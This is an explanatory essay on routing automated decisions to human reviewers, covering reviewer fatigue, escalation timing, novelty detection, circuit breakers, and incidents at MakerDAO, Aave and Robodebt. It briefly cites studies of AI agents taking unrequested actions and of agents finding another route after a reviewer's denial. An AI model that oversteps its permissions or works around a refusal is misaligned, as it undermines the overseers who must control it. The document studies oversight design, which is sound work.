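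A catch rate can only be measured if there is a right answer, and reviewers may not agree on one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* measures disagreement on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. The paper's author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and deliberately included many ambiguous or disguised actions. Language models playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, then labelled the same actions.

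The paper reports their agreement as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P* is the share of pairs of reviewers who give a case the same label, averaged over all cases, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means 71% of pairs agree.

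Much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If human reviewers differed as much, a seller's chance of keeping an account would depend on who reviewed the case. An operator could reduce that luck by writing down how much risk it accepts for each type of decision. It could also have two people review each contested suspension, which would double the work on those cases.

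These numbers come from language models told to behave differently, so they don't measure how often real reviewers disagree. The paper also limits its argument to decisions without an objective answer. Many payment frauds are eventually discovered, and for those an operator can check the software's and the reviewers' decisions against what happened, then rely on whichever does better.

The same paper simulates a reviewer who gets tired. If ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

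*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* cases. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each case, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action that comes 20th, but has only a 30% chance of catching one that comes 60th. A needless escalation therefore does harm in the model by using up attention before a dangerous case arrives.

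The simulation varies the share of actions that the software escalates and counts the dangerous actions that take effect, either because the software allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
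| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds at every capacity tested. Before accounting for fatigue, the paper's calculation had favoured sending almost everything to a person, because it treats a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

The paper says its fatigue curve is an assumption, and the result follows from it. The formula has no term for rest, so breaks have no effect. It also starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the outset. The best escalation rates are high because the author chose so many difficult actions, so they are not a guide for a marketplace that escalates 1% of its cases. The simulation's reasoning is more useful. It fits the direction of Anthropic's results, although the curve does not fit their level. The paper also suggests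 that keeping routine cases away from reviewers makes it harder to overload them deliberately.

### Taking over a case that has already gone badly

A reviewer may also receive a case that software has been handling for some time. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standardised inquiries. These workers could take over any of the agent's chats, and they also handled other chats themselves. The other 345 workers in the experiment handled all their chats without the agent.

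Standardised chats made up 5.8% of the total. With the agent, they became shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days did not change measurably.

Software monitored the agent's chats and escalated them when the inquiry exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer had become frustrated or sceptical. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats to a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled, and compared the results.

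| How the chat reached a person | Chats | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a technical limit | 4,879 | None measurable | None measurable |
| Software detected an upset customer | 954 | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| It did not | 3,874 | None measurable | −0.86 |

When the agent reached a technical limit, workers could make up for it, although these chats took about a fifth longer than comparable ones. After a customer became upset, chats took 40% to 50% longer, depending on how one converts the paper's logarithmic estimate, and more customers had to come back. Workers also seemed to try less hard in these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and they sought information and proposed solutions less actively.

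Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, when workers may already have considered the case hopeless. Technical handovers and those that workers started themselves came much earlier. If they are right, an operator should escalate before the customer gives up on the process, even if the software could continue.

Late handover is a plausible explanation for the poor results, but the experiment did not test it directly. Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, not when each chat went to a person. The matching used characteristics such as the type of issue and the customer's history, which cannot identify the customers in the comparison group who would have become just as upset. Some of the poor results may therefore be due to the customers rather than the late handover. Workers who stepped in early may also have picked the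 chats they could still rescue.

Ratings are weak evidence for the timing explanation because they fell by almost as much in chats that never reached a person. The increase in repeat contacts is stronger evidence, since it appeared only after emotional handovers. A proper test would randomise the moment of handover. Newer agents may fail less often, or in different ways, than a system from mid-2024.

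The closest parallel in the marketplace is an appeal, such as the one from the seller suspended over refunds that the marketplace's own billing error had caused. The seller explains the error, and an automated system replies three times by citing the same rule. By the time a person reads the file, the seller is angry and has lost several hours of sales. Sending the appeal to a person after the first automated reply fails would be simple and would not require software that detects anger. It would also create more reviews, including some for appeals that a second automated reply would have settled. At Alibaba, the agent completed 35% of its chats without any handover, and escalating every chat immediately would have sent those to people too.

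### Conditions that help reviewers

The Alibaba experiment also provides some of the best field evidence for taking routine work off people. Workers who had the agent got ratings 0.09 points higher on the chats they still handled from start to finish. They switched away from these chats less often and spent less time on other chats. Unlike the comparison of handovers, this result comes from the randomised groups. The improvement is small, but the agent took over only part of a small category of work.

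However, people don't necessarily make better decisions when they get fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, the higher of the two catch rates mentioned at the start. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they had a short session, a plain-language description of each action and many questionable actions to find.

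In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent people the other ten, including all seven questionable ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the questionable actions, so removing harmless requests brought no visible gain. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, received about 11 requests each and approved two thirds of the questionable actions they saw. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

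Yan recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions. In the group that approved everything individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Still, the experiment is evidence against simply assuming that people will examine eleven requests more carefully than eighteen.

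The choice of software can also affect how many cases people need to review, even between systems that are about equally accurate on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each system to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases from one and 29.6% from the other.

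Reviewers also need time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time spent on repairs, so longer reviews would not necessarily catch more defects. Still, the marketplace's six-minute average is close to the time programmers spent when they missed the defect, so its reviews may be too short. If they took 10.8 minutes, the marketplace would need at least eight reviewers on duty instead of five.

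In 34 of the 43 tasks where the programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at four or five out of five. An operator therefore cannot find weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. An operator who relied on activity logs could also misjudge reviews. Programmers who caught a defect spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who rewarded visible activity might discourage behaviour that helps reviewers find errors.

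Feedback may help people catch hidden defects. After three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Visible failures seemed to make them more attentive only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

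More time helps little if the evidence is missing. Permission prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approving the request also authorises whatever code the script contains. A marketplace makes the same mistake if it asks a reviewer to approve a suspension and shows her only the seller's 300 refunds in one minute. The refunds are real, so she has no reason to refuse. To find the billing error, she would need the marketplace's billing log, the seller's explanation and an estimate of what a suspension would cost.

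A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that lists what a task requires and what the agent assumed, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the existing display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the team's earlier tests, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. These are early results from a small sample, but they suggest that reviewers should see the underlying evidence as well as an account of how the software reached its decision.

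The operator could also hide the software's draft ruling until the reviewer has recorded her own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they rely on an AI's answer. Each case would take longer, so an operator might reserve this method for permanent suspensions and other decisions that are hard to undo.

People can also review at a more useful time, before the agent starts work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of one on each step, and others that let the reviewer approve with changes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits and planned with their agents beforehand, as well as watching them work and checking the results. Claude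 Code's users reject 39% of plans, which fits this pattern of planning beforehand. In a marketplace, one careful review of a new suspension rule may prevent more wrong suspensions than hundreds of quick reviews of individual cases, provided the reviewer can see which past cases the rule would have caught.

Finally, a refusal must have an effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* asks what a denial means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. A marketplace has this problem if a reviewer lifts a suspension and another automatic rule imposes it again a minute later. Reviewers may also never learn whether they made a difference. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed AI interactions for three months, and better interface design did not resolve their doubts about whether their interventions mattered. The paper attributes these doubts to the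 lack of any link from the tutors' interventions back to the system and the people it affected.

A marketplace could tell reviewers what happened to the sellers they reinstated. It should also make refusing as easy as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a reviewer with twenty cases waiting has an incentive to approve.

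## When a novel case goes to the wrong tier

Reviewers can correct only the cases they receive, and a new kind of case may never reach them. An operator builds its routing rule from past cases, so a new kind of case can look normal on everything the rule measures.

Suppose a seller in the hypothetical marketplace starts offering refund insurance for five cents, promising to repay the buyer of any dataset that turns out to be useless. The marketplace's records have no field for this new kind of promise, so each sale looks like an ordinary five-cent purchase, with a known seller, instant delivery and no dispute. But the seller keeps no reserves, and one bad batch of data could leave thousands of buyers with claims the seller cannot pay.

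A model's confidence offers little protection, because it can be highest where the model has no relevant training data. Software trained to separate honest refunds from abusive ones might learn that many identical refunds in a minute indicate abuse. The 300 refunds from the marketplace's billing fault would fit that pattern unusually strongly. The software would probably score the suspension higher than most real cases of abuse, so a confidence threshold would allow it.

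### The limits of novelty detection

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the data a model learned from. Some use the model's uncertainty about its answer. Others measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity measures unfamiliarity. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one of the two with high confidence, because it has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs. It may also have low confidence about an ordinary animal that looks a bit like both. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem.

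That argument is about classifiers, but it also applies to disputes. Learning to judge refunds does not require software to represent whether the marketplace's billing system works, so a detector built on that software will not distinguish two cases that differ only in that respect.

Even a good detector would flag far more ordinary cases than new ones. Suppose 50 of the marketplace's 100,000 daily cases are new in a way that matters, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 40 new cases and about 5,000 ordinary ones, but five reviewers can finish only 1,200 cases a day. Fewer than one flagged case in a hundred would be worth their time. A stricter cutoff that flags only 1% of ordinary cases would still send reviewers about 1,000 of them a day, most of what they can finish, and it would miss more of the 50 new cases.

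The operator wouldn't know the 80% figure either, because it can measure detection only on new cases it has thought of, for example by leaving one known type of fraud out of the training data. A detector is still useful as one trigger among several, but the operator has to plan for the cases it misses.

### How often a working system picks the wrong tier

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) gives a rare figure from a working system, AgentRunner, which carries out tasks such as scheduling and preparing training programmes for companies with many branches. It has three tiers. Light runs tasks almost directly, Standard adds an AI critic that reviews the plan first, and Full also checks the result and tries to repair failures. The tiers differ mainly in how much automatic checking a task gets. A person has to confirm an action when another part of the system rates its risk as medium or high.

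Pan and Hou report that about 3.4% of tasks start in the wrong tier and say that escalation mitigates this, but they do not explain how they identified those tasks. If the figure refers to their sample of 537 tasks from four weeks of operation, that is about 18 tasks. The system moved 8.2% of tasks, or about 44, to a higher tier during execution. It does this when a Light task tries to change data, the critic finds an undisclosed risk, the task spreads to more branches or brands, or the risk rating rises. The designers already knew about all of these danger signs. A task that is dangerous in a new way could finish in the Light tier without showing any of them.

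The paper suggests training a better classifier on labels derived from the final check. That check is normally part of the Full tier, which handled 14.9% of tasks, while 54.7% ran in Light. These labels would therefore reveal some tasks that received too much checking, but hardly any that received too little. To find the true rate of misrouted tasks, an operator would have to sample tasks at random from every tier and have people decide where each one belonged.

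AgentRunner's risk score also lets past cases affect how new ones are treated. The score is a weighted sum of four parts: the type of operation (35%), the number of objects affected (25%), whether the task crosses brands or locations (25%), and how often similar tasks failed in the last 30 days (15%). Pan and Hou do not specify the failure rate for a task unlike any other. If the system uses zero, an untried task gets the same failure rate as one that has never failed. They calibrated the weights on 120 tasks labelled by experts, which is too few to include many rare kinds.

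### A new case executed as routine

Automatic decisions often depend on a condition that the software never checks. Auctions at MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, depended on bidders competing. A borrower locks ether, Ethereum's currency, in a "vault" and borrows Dai, a stablecoin meant to be worth one dollar. If the ether becomes worth too little to secure the loan, software auctions it for Dai. Most of the bidders are bots called keepers, and their competition was supposed to bring the price close to the market price.

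On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value in 36 hours, and so many people tried to move money at once that transactions became slow and expensive. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions of collateral from around 1,200 vaults, with only about four keepers to bid. One keeper ran out of Dai for several hours, and the Maker Foundation's bot had technical problems. Two keepers began to bid almost nothing, and they won the auctions in which nobody outbid them. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* puts the value of the ether sold this way at over $8 million.

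The machine tier made all of these decisions. Each auction was routine by its tests, because the vault was below its limit and the highest bid won. The lack of competition was new. People stepped in when holders of MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, voted to change the auction settings to suit a congested network. MakerDAO calls this response quick but gives no times. The system had to issue new MKR to cover a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai, and by 29 March it had raised 5.3 million.

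Some of the borrowers lost all their collateral, and in September MakerDAO decided not to compensate them, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020).

The first visible sign of trouble was an auction that sold valuable collateral for nearly nothing. Software can check whether a result is plausible even if it cannot recognise the cause. A rule against settling any auction at less than half the latest market price would have stopped the near-zero bids from winning. It would also have left loans unpaid while ether kept falling, but keeping the collateral as it lost value would still have been better than giving it away.

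A marketplace could apply the same remedy by delaying any automatic decision with an unusual outcome, such as a refund larger than the original price or the suspension of a seller with five years of good sales. This would not catch the refund insurance, because its early sales all end well. To catch it, someone would have to read a sample of ordinary transactions and notice what was being sold.

### One wrong rule applied to thousands of cases

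When software applies a wrong rule, the damage can spread to many accounts within minutes. A well-documented example occurred in March 2026 at Aave, a group of lending markets run by smart contracts. Aave's borrowers post collateral, and when it is worth too little, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the corresponding collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation.

Some borrowers used wstETH, a token that represents ether earning a return. Its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly as the return accumulates. Aave caps the rate it will accept, so that nobody can inflate the value of their collateral and borrow against it:

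cap = *s* + *g* × *t*.

Here *s* is a past exchange rate used as a reference, *g* is the permitted growth per second, and *t* is the time since the reference date.

On 10 March, automated software run by Chaos Labs, which manages risk for Aave, tried to update this reference. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the software tried to raise *s* from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But a safety limit in the smart contract allowed an increase of only 3% every three days, so *s* rose only to 1.1919. The date had no such limit, so it moved to seven days earlier as planned. Aave therefore added only a week's growth to a rate that was too low, producing a cap of 1.1939. This was about 2.85% below the real exchange rate, so loans that were safe at the real rate appeared to have too little collateral.

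The losses came much faster than the human response. The times below are from *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), an early report by LlamaRisk, another group that assesses risk for Aave. A third-party site hosts a copy of the report.

| Time on 10 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:46 | The software changes the cap, and liquidations begin |
| 11:48 | The last of 47 liquidations takes place |
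| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused further automatic updates |
| 14:11 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has found the cause |
| 15:54 | People correct the price by hand |

In those two minutes, liquidators repaid about $26.6 million of debt and took collateral from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk estimates the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million. About two hours earlier, people had approved the software's authority to make updates, but the machine tier made this change, which was the software's first.

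The first public sign was liquidations that occurred even though the market price had not fallen. LlamaRisk says in its *Post-Mortem*, a reply to the report by Chaos Labs, that it noticed them within minutes. Faster detection would have helped little, since the liquidations were over in two minutes. There may have been an earlier warning. Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous account, relays a report that the software had calculated a similar mismatch a month earlier, before it was connected to Aave's contracts.

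The case was novel because of the age of the reference rate. Chaos Labs explains that nobody had updated it for over a year and that its tests did not cover such an old value. Yet the software had enough information to detect an unusual case, because it had calculated a 6.1% increase and found that it could make only 3%. An operator could require a person to review any action that a safeguard has changed before that action takes effect. Chaos Labs planned something similar, with people stepping in when an update would need too many automatic steps. It also planned to block any cap below the current exchange rate plus some room for growth.

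LlamaRisk argues that a simulation on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error before the update. Where a rule applies to separate cases, an operator can also introduce it gradually. If a new suspension rule covers 5,000 cases a day, applying it to 1% of them would produce 50 decisions a day, which reviewers could read in five hours of work. Aave could not have done this because one price applied to every borrower in a market.

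Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments, repeated the same failure for years. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme took annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in half a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. The system would then flag her truthful reports as false and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

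Irregular income was already common among people on benefits, but the government had now removed a human step. Officers had previously investigated such differences, for example by asking employers for pay records, but the new system left recipients to disprove the calculation. The number of reviews grew from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. That increase and the complaints that followed were early signs of trouble, but the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, more than three years after it introduced the automated version. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

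An ordinary review of the calculations would not have stopped Robodebt, because the software divided by 26 correctly. Someone had to check whether it was the right calculation under the law. In a marketplace, the people who approve a rule should therefore see worked examples in which it could go wrong, as well as its average accuracy.

### Harm from actions below every threshold

Some failures don't come from a single bad decision. A data seller's quality may slip by 1% a week while the marketplace compares each week with the one before and alerts a reviewer only after a drop of 5%. After a year, quality is down by about 41%, but no reviewer has been alerted because each weekly drop was too small.

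Aave's reference rate became outdated in much the same way. Chaos Labs puts the exchange rate's normal growth at 0.06% to 0.08% a week, far below the 3% limit on updates. But the gap grew with each week that passed without an update, until the required increase was 6.1%, more than the limit allowed.

A slow failure is also hard to tell from a deliberate policy. In February 2026, almost all the ether that lenders had supplied to one of Aave's markets was out on loan, which makes it hard for lenders to withdraw. Automated software was supposed to discourage borrowing by raising a rate setting. LlamaRisk's *Retro* found that the software first lowered the setting from 8% to 6.5%. When a second shortage began a week later, the software took 43 hours to respond. LlamaRisk considered 8% the published minimum and found that the setting was below it for 125 hours in one stretch.

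Chaos Labs replied in the same thread that 8% was a starting value, and that it lowered the rate on purpose because sharply higher interest might have made borrowers sell in a hurry. Its software also skips updates that are too small. Both accounts fit the visible record, since outsiders could see each change but not the settings behind it. An operator that records whether a person or a program made each decision, and why, can at least settle such a question later.

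Accumulating harm usually appears first as a trend in a total, which the operator can detect by comparing the total with a fixed starting point. If the marketplace compared the data seller's quality with its level at the start of the year, a 5% limit would trigger an alert after six weeks. The operator also needs totals over several periods, since a daily limit can miss a loss that builds up over a month. Agents or their owners may also deliberately keep their actions below a threshold, which is harder to do when the operator tracks totals.

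### A shock that sends everything to people

A routing rule that escalates unusual cases can work well until many cases are unusual at once. Suppose an outage at a large cloud provider makes thousands of deliveries late. Each dispute differs from past ones in the same way, so the rule escalates all of them. If the escalation rate rises from 1% to 10%, the human tier gets 10,000 cases a day, about eight times as many as it can review. An urgent fraud case may then wait behind thousands of disputes about late deliveries.

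US stock markets went through something similar on Monday, 24 August 2015. Under a rule that still applied to one security at a time, software paused trading in a security for five minutes when orders would have moved its price too far from its recent average. That morning, it did so 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares), an average of more than three pauses each.

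The human part of the system slowed down at the same moment. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens trading partly by hand, especially on volatile days, so the shock created more manual work just when traders most needed prices. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the findings of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The staff found that five minutes after the normal opening time, NYSE had opened only 38% of its stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large companies. By 9:45 it had opened 86%. Nasdaq, another exchange, opened its stocks electronically at the normal time of 9:30.

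This delay also kept a market-wide safeguard from taking effect. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have paused the whole market for 15 minutes. But the index still used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that had not opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%, while a large fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%. The index remained well above comparable measures until about 9:42, by which time people had opened most of the delayed stocks.

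Here, the machine tier ordered the pauses while people controlled many of the openings. The case was new because so many securities were affected at once while an index was full of old prices. The late openings do not explain everything. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also very volatile, although Nasdaq's stocks had opened on time. According to the SEC staff findings in Hedge Fund Alpha, there were over 90% fewer offers than normal to buy or sell exchange-traded products near the current price in the opening minutes. Most funds were not paused; Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, count pauses in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds.

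In a marketplace, the earliest sign of such a shock would be a rise in escalations from many unrelated sellers, before the queue grows long. The software should then group the disputes over late deliveries for a single ruling, while disputes with other features, such as signs of fraud, keep their own place in the queue.

### A new case and an old template

Correct routing does not help if the reviewer treats the new case as a familiar one. Suppose the routing rule flags the refund insurance as unusual and sends one of the claims to a person. Her screen labels it "dispute over data quality" and offers three buttons: full refund, partial refund or no refund. She confirms that the dataset was useless, orders the seller to pay, and closes the case in six minutes. She doesn't think to check whether the seller could pay the other 4,000 claims, because nothing on the form refers to them.

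Her ruling may make the problem worse. If the marketplace stores it as a correct answer, similar claims will no longer look new, and the software will settle them automatically, repeating her misclassification.

Robodebt shows how a correct human decision can also remain confined to its own case. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the scheme kept using averaging for more than two and a half years. Each appeal could correct one person's debt, but no procedure forced officials to reconsider the rule that had produced it.

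An operator might notice this failure when reviewers spend no longer on cases flagged as new than on ordinary ones, or give the same standard reasons for both. Several appeals that fit no existing category might be another sign.

The operator should first tell the reviewer why she received the case. The form should let her answer that no existing rule fits, and should pass that answer to whoever maintains the rules. For cases that the routing rule flags as new, the operator could ask a second person to review the facts before seeing the first ruling. It should keep these rulings out of the software's training data until someone confirms that they are suitable precedents. These steps take time, so they make sense only for a small number of cases. With 20 cases a day, a second half-hour review of each would add ten hours of work a day, slightly less than half of one round-the-clock position.

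### Provisional execution

When an operator cannot recognise a new case in advance, it can limit the damage by making automatic decisions provisional. For example, the software might approve a payment at once but keep the money in escrow for six hours. A marketplace that releases 2,000 payments a day, averaging $50 each, would have about $25,000 tied up at any moment. At 10% annual interest, this costs about $7 a day, although a seller who needs the money immediately may lose much more.

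The delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice a problem and act. At Aave, Chaos Labs confirmed the pause in automatic updates 87 minutes after the error, so a one-hour delay would have expired too early. Delay also doesn't suit every decision. If Aave held seized collateral for six hours before handing it over, liquidators would bear the risk that its price fell in the meantime. They might demand a larger discount or stay away, and MakerDAO's auctions show what can happen when too few bidders take part.

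Compensation can partly replace reversal where the loss is only money. Aave's token holders received *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, a proposal to repay the borrowers, who had done nothing wrong. Chaos Labs estimated that the treasury would need to contribute at most 345 ETH after some of the liquidators' gains were recovered. Compensation works only if the operator is able and willing to pay, and it would do little for a seller whose customers left during a wrongful suspension.

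Provisional execution is the best default for decisions that the operator can really undo, because it does not depend on recognising that a case is new. It protects less well against slow harm, which may appear only after the delay has ended.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a class of actions when a measurement passes a limit. It suits sudden errors that affect many cases. Suppose the marketplace normally suspends 144 sellers a day, an average of one every ten minutes, and the breaker stops automatic suspensions after ten in a ten-minute period. If suspensions were independent, chance alone would trigger the breaker less than once a century. If a faulty rule was about to suspend 1,000 sellers at once, the breaker would stop it after the tenth. But a rule that caused one extra wrongful suspension an hour would not trigger the breaker, and would affect 168 sellers in a week.

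What a breaker measures matters as much as its limit. In 2015, the market-wide breaker relied on an index that was out of date because many stocks had not opened. A breaker should use data that the disturbance is unlikely to distort, and the operator should treat missing data as a warning instead of filling the gap with old values.

At Aave, a limit on the dollar price of wstETH would probably have missed the error, since ether's price often moves by 2.85% in a day. The exchange rate between wstETH and stETH is much steadier, so a 2.85% fall would stand out at once, as it would reverse about 40 weeks of normal growth. Almost any limit would have caught the larger error at Moonwell, another lender, which briefly priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12 in February 2026, according to Rekt.

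Community members asked Chaos Labs why a breaker could not pause liquidations after such a fall. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported exchange rate to block a price that an attacker has inflated. A breaker that treated every gap as an error could disable this protection during an attack. This is a fair objection to a simple automatic breaker, but software could still check each update before it takes effect. It can compare the proposed cap with the reported rate and refer the update to a person if the new cap would suddenly reduce the value of everyone's collateral.

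Stopping is also easier than starting again. The fund-industry group ICI argues that the trading pauses of August 2015 worked but that reopening went less well. One market participant quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle, so trading in some funds stopped again soon after it resumed. A marketplace should therefore decide in advance what conditions must be met before automatic decisions resume. After a billing fault, for example, it might require billing records to match for an hour, then restart with a small share of cases.

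### Cumulative limits

A cumulative limit caps the total effect of many decisions. The marketplace might let software suspend sellers with combined sales of up to $20,000 a day and require a person's approval beyond that. Unlike a breaker based on the number of actions, this limit would also respond to a few decisions against very large sellers. It is useful against new kinds of cases because it works without anyone predicting what might go wrong.

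Even with the limit, the full amount could be lost every day if nobody notices. The limit can also interrupt legitimate work, because a real wave of fraud might use up the allowance by noon, and later cases would then have to wait for reviewers. A separate allowance for short holds would let the software keep freezing payments while people decide on the suspensions.

Aave's 3% rule shows a less obvious danger. It was meant to stop a compromised operator from raising the rate too quickly, and it did hold the increase to 3%. But the update contained two numbers that had to be consistent with each other, and the rule reduced one without adjusting the other. An operator should make such limits reject the whole action or recalculate all its parts, instead of allowing only the part within the limit.

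This interaction also suggests that more safeguards don't always help. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, provided that the layers mostly fail for different reasons. At Aave, the price cap and the limit on updates were both safeguards, but together they caused harm that testing each one alone would not have revealed.

### Sending a whole class of cases to people

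During a disturbance, an operator may stop software from handling some class of cases entirely. This is reasonable when the operator knows which cases are affected but not yet what is wrong. It also takes a lot of staff time if people must then review each case. If the marketplace normally settles 5,000 delivery disputes a day by machine, moving them all to its five reviewers would give them more than four times as many as they could handle in a day, even if they did nothing else.

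People can act much faster if they decide for the class as a whole. Aave did this after discovering a problem with rsETH, another token based on ether. According to the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the people with emergency powers began to freeze all reserves of the token and a related version across eleven markets at about 19:00 UTC on 18 April 2026. Nobody could supply or borrow more of these tokens. Borrowers could still repay, and liquidations continued, so the freeze stopped new exposure without suspending the rules for existing loans.

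A marketplace could respond to the cloud outage in the same way. One reviewer could suspend automatic refunds for late deliveries from the affected region, leave all other refunds to the software, and extend deadlines for buyers and sellers. A sample of 50 disputes would then show whether a common ruling was fair. Any seller with an unusual reason for being late could still ask for an individual review.

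Freezing a broader class of decisions delays more harmless cases, but if the class is too narrow, the fault continues elsewhere. An operator can prepare by labelling each decision with what it depends on, such as the rule version, price source, software model and cloud provider. When one of these fails, the operator can stop only the decisions that depend on it.

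## Stress tests of the boundary

An operator can look for faults like the one at Aave with a stress test, which tries the boundary under loads or situations harsher than normal. The operator should set the pass conditions beforehand, because almost any result can be made to look acceptable afterwards. Tests that use only old records or written scenarios cost little, but those that involve real reviewers and real money reveal more.

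### Replaying past cases

The easiest test is a replay, in which the operator runs old cases through a new routing rule and counts where each would have gone. Suppose the marketplace escalates rulings below 96.6% confidence to reviewers, which comes to 1,500 a day, and is considering lowering the threshold to 95%, which would reduce that to 1,000. Reviewers have already decided the 500 cases a day in between, so the operator can look up how many of the software's drafts they corrected. If they corrected 21 a day, the new threshold would let roughly 21 more errors a day take effect.

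A replay works better for testing a looser boundary than a stricter one. If the operator wants to raise the threshold to 98%, the extra cases are ones that the software executed by itself, and nobody knows which of those rulings were wrong unless someone complained. The old records therefore can't show how much the stricter threshold would help. The operator should also keep the original arrival times, since five reviewers can handle 1,000 cases spread over a day but not 125 in one hour.

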